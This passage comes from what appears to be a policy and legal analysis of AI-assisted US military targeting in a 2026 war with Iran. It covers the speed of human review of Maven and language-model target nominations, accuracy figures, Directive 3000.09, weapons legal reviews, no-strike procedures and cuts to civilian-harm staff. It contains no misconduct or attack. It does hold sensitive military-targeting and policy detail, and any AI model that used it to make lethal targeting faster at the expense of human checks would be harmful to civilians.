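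Evidence from wars is more relevant but much less controlled. Israeli officers in Gaza reviewed AI-selected targets only very quickly before a strike, according to reporting by the magazine +972 that Airwars summarises. An expert quoted by Common Dreams (2026) said each approval took 20 seconds, with an accepted error rate of 10 per cent. At that rate, one officer could approve 1,000 targets in under six hours. So even a staff with 14 minutes for each target might use only a fraction of that time.

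Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that quick approval makes the line between decision support and autonomous weapons superficial in practice. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (2026), she also describes an Israeli language model that mistranslated an Arabic word for "payment" in intercepted communications as "payload", which put people on a target list before someone caught the error. Khlaaf worries that under time pressure the next reviewer won't look. In this case, a useful reviewer needed the original Arabic and the ability to read it.

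Many reviewers may have neither enough time nor access to the underlying data. Brian Hudson writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that a person who sees only a final recommendation, can't inspect the data behind it and has seconds to decide is not exercising independent judgment. Adding reviewers does not help much if they all read the same summary. Having a second reviewer examine the satellite image is more useful than having five approve a written description of it.

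*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes a risk that remains even with tight guardrails. When people and machines depend on each other but work at different speeds, the machines can end up setting the pace. A staff with 600 target nominations waiting will feel pressure to clear them, whatever its written procedure requires.

People working without AI did not necessarily check well either. Larry Lewis, who advised the State Department and the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He thinks AI that only copies existing tasks will produce the same error faster. A fair test would therefore compare a staff using Maven with the same staff working without it, on the same targets and with the same deadline. The Pentagon does not seem to have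 published such a comparison.

### How accurate the tools are

The public accuracy figures for Maven are old. In early tests it recognised tanks less reliably than human analysts did, but it was then a much simpler program for recognising objects in images. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have released newer results. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that the systems have a baseline accuracy of 30 to 60 per cent, but she named no test, and her range matches the early Maven results. Neither set of numbers should be applied to the version that US forces used in Iran.

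They are even less informative about Claude. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) explains that a language model predicts a sequence of words from statistical probability, so it will probably be right most of the time but not always. A commander needs to know how often the model drops an important caveat from an intelligence file or misreads an intercept. The commander also needs to know whether those mistakes look any different from correct answers, because a fluent summary gives no sign that a caveat is missing.

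Even perfect object recognition would not settle the legal question. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, the survivor, Barakat, told NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was about who was inside it.

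Shabibi, working with Airwars, also tried to measure what happened to civilians after Maven arrived in a war. The algorithms reached Somalia in December 2017. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before that date, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes, but deaths per strike also rose, from about 0.4 to about 0.5, and the share of strikes that reportedly harmed civilians went from roughly one in seven to more than one in five.

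These figures can't show that Maven caused the change. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes there. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI, which makes the effect almost impossible to isolate, according to the investigation itself. The figures still weaken the claim that Maven has made strikes safer for civilians, because if the software did reduce harm in Somalia, other changes outweighed the benefit.

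### Whether an attacker can plead its own speed

The law of armed conflict sets no minimum review time and no maximum number of strikes a day. It also does not require a pause after a disastrous mistake, which is why Hudson wants Congress to require one. Just Security observes that even the bills senators introduced in 2026 do not specify how much time a human reviewer needs.

Pace therefore matters only through the duty to take feasible precautions, which applies to each attack separately. If staff could practicably have looked at a new image of a building and did not, the attack may be unlawful no matter how many others took place that day.

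A predictable number of mistakes does not by itself make any particular strike illegal. In the invented example with a 1 per cent error rate, the commander can reasonably believe that each target is lawful while knowing that about ten of the thousand are not. But knowledge about errors changes what is reasonable next time. Suppose a unit finds that most of its wrong targets came from database entries more than three years old. Re-checking old entries is then an obvious precaution, and the unit would struggle to justify skipping it. A unit can't learn this if it never counts its mistakes, and Lewis considers that failure the biggest risk. He told O'Connor that it matters less whether a human or a machine decides than whether anyone checks the answer afterwards.

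The harder dispute is over whether an attacker can plead lack of time when its own choices caused the shortage. Human Rights Watch would not accept that excuse, and the invented review teams illustrate why. With 100 targets a day, ten teams have 144 minutes for each target, enough to order a new image, search an ordinary online map and telephone the analyst who wrote the original entry. If the commander raises the number to 1,000 without adding staff, most of those checks no longer fit. Neither the enemy's conduct nor the buildings have changed, so the shortage comes entirely from the commander's order.

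The main reply is that speed can be a military necessity. An enemy crew preparing to launch a missile won't wait for a drone to make a second pass. Lyngaas describes the "OODA loop", US Air Force colonel John Boyd's model of combat decisions, in which the side that observes, decides and acts faster has an advantage. Speed can also protect a force's own people. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command credits AI with cutting the time it takes to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute. Commanders can rely on such reasons without a special exception, because the definition of "feasible" already includes military considerations.

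This reply is convincing for the missile crew but much less so for a fixed building on a list. The United States and Israel chose the date of the attack. Surprise may explain why they wanted to hit air defences, missile sites and commanders almost at once, before Iran could move or hide them, but staff could still have re-examined fixed sites in the preceding weeks. Some facts appear only at the end, such as people arriving at a building an hour before the strike, and a large simultaneous attack makes it harder to watch for them. So the need for surprise might excuse missing a late change, but not relying on a database entry that nobody had opened for years.

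A faster campaign might end sooner and cost fewer lives on both sides, and a commander could in good faith see that as a reason to accept a less thorough review. The law doesn't specify how much checking a commander may give up to shorten a war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that speed brought this benefit in Iran. He told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. He may be right about strategy, but a lawyer would have to judge commanders by what they could reasonably have expected in February, not by how the war looked in November.

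Another reply is that AI frees up time for checking. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that human analysts can examine at most 4 per cent of the intelligence they have, so a tool that reads the rest could find warnings nobody would otherwise have seen. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports that 20 soldiers with Maven matched the output of about 2,000 staff in 2003. If the ten teams used software to compare all 1,000 targets with recent images and public maps, and it flagged 100 as changed or doubtful, they could spend five minutes on each of the other 900 and still have 99 minutes for each flagged one. That would probably be a better review than spending 14.4 minutes on every target, provided the software seldom misses a building that has become a school.

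Whether this happens depends on what commanders do with the time. *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (Georgia Tech, 2026), written by a former navy intelligence officer, argues that digital systems are only as good as the organisations that use them. A force could keep most of the 2,000 people and have them check targets, or keep 20 and strike more. The signs so far point towards more strikes. Vision of Humanity says Maven is optimised to process 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which is one every 3.6 seconds if a single person takes them in turn. Feldstein told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and Lewis said that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

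Cooper has said that AI cuts processes that took hours or days to seconds. If those processes include comparing a target with last month's satellite image, the Pentagon can't easily argue that its staff had no time to do it.

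## Pentagon directives on autonomous weapons and legal review, and what they leave out

The law of armed conflict sets no minimum time for human review, so the Pentagon would have to set one itself. Directive 3000.09, the policy its officials cite most often, does not set one either. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, approved the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in January 2023 to replace one from 2012. Its main purpose is to prevent weapons with some autonomy from attacking unintended targets, and most of it probably does not apply to software that recommends targets to an officer.

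### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive covers two kinds of weapon. An autonomous weapon system can attack without an operator's input, even if an operator can watch and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that homes in on a tank chosen by a soldier is semi-autonomous. A specific group means something like one column of tanks, so a drone told to find and attack any tank of a certain model counts as autonomous.

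Designers must build both kinds so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive never defines this phrase and does not require a person to approve each attack. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) suggests that broader human decisions about where and how to use a weapon may be enough. On that reading, a captain who sends a drone to attack any armoured vehicle in a five-kilometre square during the next hour has exercised judgment without seeing any of them. That might be appropriate in an empty desert but not near a town. The vague wording lets one policy cover very different weapons, but makes a breach hard to prove. When the revision came out, Breaking Defense quoted a Pentagon official who called it "not a major policy change" and said it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon.

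Under the directive, testers must check that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for more input. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, and the relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources. If engineers change the software, testers must confirm that the critical safety features still work. The directive calls for "acceptable levels" of risk and specifies that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking.

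Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before forces use them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They must verify that the weapon allows appropriate human judgment and that lawyers have reviewed it. Before development, they must also verify that the design and the planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

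Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior approval if nobody intends to use them in an autonomous mode. Some autonomous weapons are exempt too, such as a supervised gun that shoots down missiles approaching a crewed ship. Similar exemptions cover supervised weapons that defend bases and uncrewed vehicles, but only if they target equipment, not people. Non-lethal systems that disable equipment without physical force are also exempt.

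Because the exemption depends on intended use, the same weapon may or may not need senior approval, depending on how the Pentagon plans to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. A commander who wanted to use the autonomous mode would first need the senior officials' approval, unless another exemption applied.

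Outsiders can't tell how demanding the senior review is in practice. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, found that no weapon was known to have gone through the review under the 2012 version of the directive (cited in Human Rights Watch, 2023). When campaigners asked a Pentagon official about this in January 2023, he would not comment on individual weapons. The exemptions may have covered everything the Pentagon wanted to field, or it may have carried out reviews in secret.

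### Why Maven is largely outside the directive

Suppose Maven proposes a warehouse as a target, an officer approves it, and a crew fires a missile at the coordinates. Whether the directive covers Maven depends first on whether Maven is a weapon system, because the directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". For a definition, the directive refers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which has long defined a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services and personnel that make them self-sufficient. Maven fires nothing and serves many different weapons from a headquarters, so the natural reading is that it is not a weapon system. On that reading, neither the human-judgment standard nor the testing duties apply to it.

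There is a reasonable argument that the directive does cover Maven. Its examples of semi-autonomous weapons include those that use autonomy for "cuing potential targets to operators" and "prioritizing selected targets", which is close to what Maven does. If the "related equipment" of a missile includes the software that proposed its target, Maven and the missile could together form a semi-autonomous weapon system. The Pentagon would then have to test Maven to the directive's standards, certify that its operators had the right training and make its data sources auditable. The combined system still would not need senior approval, because the officer's control over the choice of target would keep it semi-autonomous. The directive does not specify how long the officer must look at a target or what evidence the officer must see.

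If the Pentagon no longer required the officer's approval, the software and the missile would together form an autonomous weapon system, which would need senior approval for offensive strikes. So the directive gives the Pentagon a reason to keep a person at the last step, but little reason to make that person's review thorough. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model within autonomous weapon systems.

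People who want the rules to cover targeting software seem to agree that the rules don't clearly cover it now. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should be treated as a weapon system itself, which would require an updated definition. A House committee wants the Pentagon to extend the directive to software that recommends targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

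Even if the directive did apply, its tests would miss an important kind of error. They are meant to prevent an "unintended engagement", which means force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. An example is a missile that locks on to a bus instead of a tank. But suppose that software labels a dormitory as a barracks, an officer accepts the label, and the missile hits the building the officer chose. This is arguably unintended, since the officer meant to attack soldiers, but no test of the missile would have revealed the mistake. Someone would have had to test how often the software's labels are right.

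### Whether a human "has always been in the loop"

The Pentagon official who answered Lyngaas cited the 2023 directive to support the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop". That phrase does not appear in the directive. Specialists usually say that a human is "in the loop" if a weapon can't attack until a person decides it should, and "on the loop" if the weapon can attack by itself but a person can stop it. The directive permits weapons with a human only on the loop, and exempts some of them from senior approval. With senior approval, it also allows autonomous weapons that don't meet its definition of supervised weapons because an operator can't step in and end an attack.

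The official's statement is easier to defend if "in the loop" only means that a person decides to use the weapon. The directive requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and obey the law of war. But if deciding to use the weapon is enough, the captain's drone has a human in the loop even while it hunts on its own for an hour. "Always" is also a claim about what US forces have done. A policy on design and approval can't establish that, and the official cited no strike records.

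### Whether the 2023 version is still in force

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to issue the new version and called for a review every year. Just Security still described the update as pending in July, and no new version seems to have become public by early December. The 2023 text is therefore probably still in force, although the Pentagon could have replaced it without announcing the change.

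Trump's memorandum gives little detail about what the new version should contain. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, and its general policy is to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers to deployment. It does not mention human judgment over the use of force. The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war.

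Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, saw risks to American troops and allies and to the policy itself. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Gallego also objected to the "compressed" timetable. A revision could also make the policy stricter, for example by adopting the wider definition CSIS wants.

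### Legal review of new weapons

Maven might still need a legal review under a separate rule. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a member state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a member, but it has had its own system of weapons reviews since 1974, before the Protocol existed. Pentagon Directive 5000.01, on acquisition, and Directive 2311.01, on the department's law of war programme, now require these reviews. Directive 3000.09 also requires them for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including when the Pentagon modifies them.

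A reviewer looks at the weapon in general, not at any particular attack. The main questions are whether a specific rule bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether forces can aim it at a military objective. A rocket too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city would fail the review, but a rifle would pass even though a soldier could use it to murder a prisoner.

The case against reviewing Maven as a weapon is that it injures nobody by itself. Headquarters have always chosen targets using maps, filing cabinets and telephones, which nobody reviews as weapons. A rule that covered everything that informs an attack would also cover weather forecasts. The American directives also refer only to weapons and weapon systems, without Article 36's wider phrase "means or method of warfare". The Pentagon can therefore say that its rules do not require a review of Maven, even if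 a party to the Protocol might have to carry one out.

A missile's legal review should clearly cover an onboard computer that could pick the wrong building. The same program running in a headquarters could send the missile the wrong coordinates, so it arguably should be reviewed too. A system that finds, ranks and proposes hundreds of targets also changes how a force fights, so it could be a new method of warfare even if it is not a weapon.

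This second argument is fairly strong for Maven when staff set it up to nominate targets, but weak for Claude alone, since the same model also drafts emails and summarises fuel reports. If an American ally that belongs to the Protocol bought software like Maven, it would have more trouble than the Pentagon avoiding the question of definition. The ICRC recommends a legal review of decision-support systems whether or not they count as weapons.

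Maven would almost certainly pass a legal review, just as a rifle does, because people can plainly use it lawfully. The benefit of a review would come from the conditions the reviewer attached, such as a ban on using a language model's summary as the only evidence for a target. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a legal review of Maven or said whether it carried one out.

### Models that change after the review

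Maven keeps changing, whereas an artillery shell will be much the same ten years after it passes its legal review. Engineers retrain Maven's vision models, staff add to its databases, and the Pentagon can replace one language model with another. The Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, and Grok was running in Maven by June. Trump's memorandum also orders the Pentagon to change its buying procedures to allow "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models from several companies.

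Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review of an autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets "substantially differ" from what officials approved before. The weapon's owners must also watch for changes that call for more testing. The directive does not define how large a difference must be to count as substantial, and it may not apply to Maven.

The size of a change to a language model is hard to judge because a new version can be better on average but worse at the task that matters. Suppose testers give an old model and a new one 1,000 intelligence files to summarise, 50 of them in Persian. The old model leaves out an important caveat in 20 summaries, one of them from a Persian file. The new model leaves one out in 10 summaries, eight of them from Persian files. The overall error rate has fallen from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but the rate for Persian files has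 risen from 2 per cent to 16 per cent. An official who saw only the overall rate would approve the new model for use in a war in Iran.

Trump's memorandum offers one opportunity to catch such problems. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Officials could refuse approval until someone had repeated the tests. But the rule is meant to prevent companies from controlling military systems, and it does not require the approving official to consult a tester or a lawyer. The memorandum separately ordered standard testing methods for national-security AI by early October. White House officials were to review them before publication, and no public version seems to have appeared.

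### Testing for the red cross and other protected emblems

In April 2026, Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argued that the Pentagon has no specific requirement to check whether targeting algorithms recognise aid workers. The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark people and objects protected by the Geneva Conventions, and intentionally attacking those people or objects is a war crime. The article says developers train targeting systems mainly to detect threats, and that the emblems appear to be missing from the training data or treated as background noise. This last point is an inference, because the Pentagon does not publish the data.

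Aid convoys can easily resemble military ones because they often use armoured vehicles, work from guarded compounds, produce a lot of radio traffic and stay in contact with armed groups. The article also discusses a US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed an aid worker and nine other civilians after observers mistook the water containers in his car for explosives. It suggests that an algorithm may have matched the scene to an old pattern for car bombs, but concedes that nobody outside the military can know how it chose the target.

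The proposed remedy is a pass-or-fail test in which testers would show the system scenes containing a protected emblem, and the system would fail if it recommended a strike. Before deployment, commanders would also have to confirm that a system had been validated for local aid groups and civilian conditions. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees much of the Pentagon's weapons testing, would add the emblem test to the office's requirements. The Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon has halved that office's staff.

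A test like this would be cheap and its result easy to check. It would not help with schools or blocks of flats, which normally carry no such emblem, or with an ambulance whose markings are hidden from the camera. An enemy might also illegally paint a red cross on a weapons lorry. Because Maven also works from documents and databases, testers would need a written version of the test. For example, they could put one sentence about a clinic deep in a long file and check whether the summary mentions it.

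The article's legal claim is more debatable. It says the lack of a requirement falls "patently short" of the duty to take feasible precautions. A force could reply that it meets that duty in each attack by having people look for emblems. But if the Pentagon knows that its software fails to detect the red cross and that a simple test would reveal this, it is hard to say the test was not feasible. Boothby makes a similar argument about training against bias.

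### The 2020 principles and the 2024 framework

The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI apply to Maven whether or not it is a weapon, because they cover the department's AI in general. The defense secretary adopted them in February 2020, during Trump's first term. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. This means people remain responsible and use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", the department tries to minimise unintended bias, and staff can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

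Two of the principles, traceability and reliability, are hard to reconcile with a general-purpose language model. Traceability requires that users have an appropriate understanding of the technology and that its methods and data sources be auditable. Reliability requires "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing within those uses throughout the system's service life. But Claude appeals to planners mainly because they can ask it for almost anything. A test of how well it summarises reports is little evidence of how well it ranks targets, so the Pentagon would have to list the permitted tasks and test each one.

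The Pentagon does not seem to have withdrawn the principles, and the 2023 directive still requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to follow them, but their future is doubtful. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a January 2026 order, which told vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, implied a reassessment of earlier restraints. Trump's memorandum then told the Pentagon to bring all relevant policies into line with a new list of qualities (reliable, robust, steerable and controllable) that omits traceability.

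A framework that the Biden administration issued in October 2024, alongside a national security memorandum on AI, came closer to regulating target selection. It barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, or to detect civilians nearby, without rigorously testing the system for that use and having trained people oversee it. The rule applied to decision-support software even if it wasn't classified as a weapon. But agencies had broad discretion to waive safeguards, as the Brennan Center points out, including any that created "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

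Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026, so the framework seems to have been formally in force from the start of the Iran bombing in February until the April ceasefire. The Pentagon does not appear to have said whether Maven's casualty estimates met the framework's conditions. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, criticised the rescission as a loss of protection in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Trump ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, along with a classified annex, so some of the current rules may be secret.

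### What kind of limit a directive is

Directive 3000.09 binds every part of the Pentagon, including the combatant commands that fight wars. It can have practical effects even if no court enforces it. A programme manager who has skipped the tests it requires may not get permission to field a weapon, and superiors can discipline staff who ignore policy.

The Pentagon's leaders can also relax the directive. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary can waive the senior review if one of the other senior officials asks. This waiver does not cover the general human-judgment standard or the duty to follow the law of war. But the department can replace the whole directive without asking Congress, as Hicks did in 2023, and the president can order it to, as Trump has.

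People outside the government generally can't enforce such policies in court. Trump's memorandum states that it creates no rights enforceable against the United States or its officials. Directive 3000.09 does not give victims a right to sue either, and American courts usually leave internal policy to the department that wrote it. A family that lost its home to a missile could not normally use the directive to get a court to order better testing of Maven.

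Internal policy can still affect how the law of armed conflict applies to a commander. An investigator judging whether it was reasonable to rely on a model would want to know what the Pentagon had told its staff to check. While the 2020 principles were in force, an officer who ranked targets with a model that testers had approved only for summarising documents would find it hard to defend that choice. If the Pentagon dropped the principles, the officer would still have to act reasonably, but the investigator would have one fewer written standard to cite.

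## Military lawyers, rules of engagement and civilian-harm staff

The Pentagon also has target-approval procedures, which, unlike Directive 3000.09, apply no matter who or what proposed the target. The central text is Joint Publication 3-60, the military's doctrine on joint targeting, which divides the work into six phases, from setting objectives to assessing the damage. *Questions Congress Should Ask About Caribbean Boat Strikes*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes the 2018 edition. Staff can shorten the process for a target that appears suddenly, but under the doctrine they should still apply the same general rigour to intelligence. The Pentagon updated the publication in September 2024, partly to add lessons about civilian harm, according to an evaluation by its inspector general (DoD OIG, 2026).

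### Where staff can stop a nominated target

Suppose Maven nominates a building in an Iranian town as a military radio station. According to the Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), staff first check whether the nomination is complete, then whether the intelligence supports it. Intelligence agencies check the building's identity, location and function. An analyst might notice then that the mast on the roof belongs to a mobile-phone company. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online* reports that the agencies also expect a target's file to contain at least basic entries on collateral damage, meaning unintended harm to civilians and their property.

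A judge advocate, a military lawyer who advises commanders, sits on the working group that develops targets and the board that coordinates them. Doctrine requires a lawyer to be available at every step. The lawyer might object that the only evidence of a target's military use is an old database entry, and the commander might then send the nomination back for more work. But the commander decides and can overrule the lawyer. The lawyer also relies on the target's file, and has to ask for the original sources if it contains only a language model's summary.

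Staff then choose a weapon and estimate the civilian harm, and the commander decides on the strike or refers it to a superior. After approval, staff must check the target against the latest no-strike list, and the commander must call off the attack if the building turns out to be civilian.

Practice can differ between commands. DoD OIG notes that joint doctrine is official advice, not an order. It also found that the Joint Staff had not standardised how much confidence in the intelligence an officer needs before treating a target as positively identified. The Joint Staff replied that nobody had asked it to. In February 2026, 16 days before the war began, DoD OIG's classified *Management Advisory* urged the Pentagon to standardise its targeting terminology. If one command writes "probable" when it is 60 per cent sure and another when it is 90 per cent sure, a model that merges their reports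 will hide the difference.

### Rules of engagement and the rank that approves civilian deaths

Rules of engagement are orders that tell troops when and against what they may use force. They can be stricter than the law of armed conflict, but they can't permit what the law forbids. They can restrict strikes on "dual-use" sites such as power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians, or reserve some decisions for senior officers. Retired Air Force general David Deptula told Air & Space Forces Magazine that early in the Afghan war, the four-star general at Central Command had to approve every bomb (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*).

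Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the rules could also include a cutoff for expected civilian casualties. The president or the defence secretary could set it, or the regional commander could if they did not. Targets above the cutoff counted as "sensitive" and, according to the 2009 briefing, needed approval from the president or the defence secretary. With a cutoff of five, for example, a commander could approve a strike expected to cause four civilian casualties but would have to refer one expected to cause six. The cutoff determined who could approve a strike, but every strike still had to be proportionate.

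The Pentagon removed the cutoff value from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former human rights adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, objected to the removal, saying the number had forced officers to discuss how much civilian harm was acceptable. The Pentagon says its estimating process is rigorous and regularly updated.

The rules of engagement for the Iran war do not seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell what rank had to approve strikes expected to kill civilians. Hegseth said at a press conference in the first days of the war that there were "no stupid rules of engagement", according to Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours*. A defence secretary can lawfully drop a requirement for a general's signature, but not the duty to verify a target, because that comes from the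 law of armed conflict.

### No-strike lists and collateral damage estimates

Under the 2015 instruction, each regional command keeps a no-strike list for its area, and civilian schools, hospitals and mosques belong to the more sensitive of two categories. Staff start by searching the military's target database for category codes such as the one for schools, so a clinic entered as a barracks would not appear. If a school stands inside a military base, staff must assume it is a school unless they confirm otherwise, and must record it separately from the base.

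Staff must compare a no-strike list with a target list whenever either changes, which should expose any building that is on both. Normally, only the regional commander or a designated representative can remove a site's protection, so a nomination by Maven doesn't take a hospital off the no-strike list. The command must record the date and reason for any removal. There are exceptions for urgent strikes on sites that intelligence confirms the enemy is using, and for troops under fire from a protected building.

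Analysts then estimate the harm to everything near the target. They have to answer five questions:

- Is the target positively identified?
- Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
- Would another weapon or method reduce the harm and still achieve the aim?
- If not, how many civilians would the strike probably kill or injure?
- Would that be excessive, and does a more senior officer have to decide?

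For the fourth question, the 2009 briefing multiplies the affected area by the population density and a casualty factor. If a blast would affect 2,000 square metres of a market that holds 10 people per 1,000 square metres during the day, and the casualty factor is 0.5, the estimate is 10 casualties. If the density falls to one person per 1,000 square metres at night, the estimate is one. Software can do this calculation instantly, but the densities are estimates based on how people in that country usually spend their days and nights. The method also leaves out weapon malfunctions, secondary explosions and passers-by.

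Under the instruction, images used for the estimate should be no more than 90 days old, though a commander can extend this to 180 days if nothing suggests that the area has changed. This is a useful check on old images, but it does not apply to every database entry about the target. The instruction also says the estimate should not be the "sole justification" for delaying fire on a lawful target. A high estimate therefore sends the decision to someone more senior but does not itself stop the strike. The Joint Chiefs have revised the instruction several times since 2015, and Defense Daily describes one later edition as classified, so some details may have changed.

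Palantir has built a tool that does part of this checking. It checks the area around a proposed target against the no-strike list and any other data the customer adds, such as phone locations or recent photographs from aid groups. The customer chooses the radius, the data and the number of checks. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the extra data can help because the no-strike list can be out of date. A command with nobody to gather that data can search only the list.

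### The civilian-harm system and what Congress requires

The Pentagon set up a system in 2022 to supply some of that missing knowledge. After news reports about botched strikes in Afghanistan and Syria, Lloyd Austin, then the defence secretary, approved the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, with 133 actions due by September 2025. In December 2023, Department of Defense Instruction 3000.17 set standing policy. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence trained and advised the commands, which also hired their own specialists.

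By the end of 2024 the Pentagon had hired more than 160 people for civilian-harm work, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report Revealing Violations*, written by a member of the Center for Civilians in Conflict. Some mapped where people lived and the buildings and services they relied on. Others challenged the assumptions behind planned strikes or assessed reports of civilian deaths afterwards. Such staff could add a new clinic to the map before Maven nominated the building next door as a target. They could also trace a mistaken strike to a bad database entry so that similar entries could be corrected.

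The system already had faults. The Pentagon's inspector general found that its steering committee did not decide which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024. Testers found the planned database of civilian-harm reports unusable, and Central Command's own policy was still a draft in February 2025.

Congress had required only parts of this system. The defence act for 2019 requires the Pentagon to put a senior civilian official in charge of its policy on civilian casualties. That policy must include a publicly available way to report harm and a way to share lessons. The defence act for 2023 requires the secretary to operate the centre and gives it specific tasks. Neither provision seems to set a minimum number of staff.

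| Part of the system | Basis | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| A senior official and a policy on civilian casualties | Statute (note to 10 U.S.C. 134) | Congress |
| The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | Statute (10 U.S.C. 184) | Congress |
| The current text of Instruction 3000.17 | Pentagon policy | The secretary, if a new policy still meets the statute |
| The 2022 action plan and its steering committee | Pentagon policy | The secretary |
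| No-strike and damage-estimate procedures | Joint Chiefs' instruction | The Pentagon, within the law of armed conflict |
| Rules of engagement | Orders | The president, the secretary or the commander who issued them |

### The cuts since 2025

In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the military's top lawyers, saying he did not want them to be roadblocks to the president's orders. The Intercept (2026) counts the firings among the Pentagon's cuts to measures that prevent civilian casualties. These officers led the legal branches of the armed services and did not review individual target nominations at Central Command, so their removal left the lawyers in the targeting cells in place. It may plausibly have made some of those lawyers less willing to object, though this is hard to prove.

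On its first day, the new administration ordered a plan for the centre's "disestablishment", according to the Daily Herald. In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed closing the centre or greatly reducing it. The Army also wanted to drop the action plan and Instruction 3000.17. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre. By June the Army had folded it into other policy offices, according to *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025). By April 2026 Hegseth had not announced a decision, but the Pentagon had stopped much of the work and lost most of the staff.

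Just Security reports that the civilian-harm workforce fell to about 10 per cent of its original size. Central Command's team shrank from about ten people to one, and the centre's staff from nearly 40 to seven. The Intercept (2026) reported in July that the centre still had nine. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that the full plan would need $72.8 million. Congress provided $11.6 million for 2026, although the Pentagon had asked for cuts, and the 2027 request appears to include no dedicated money. The programme's defenders want Congress to guarantee funding in this year's defence bills.

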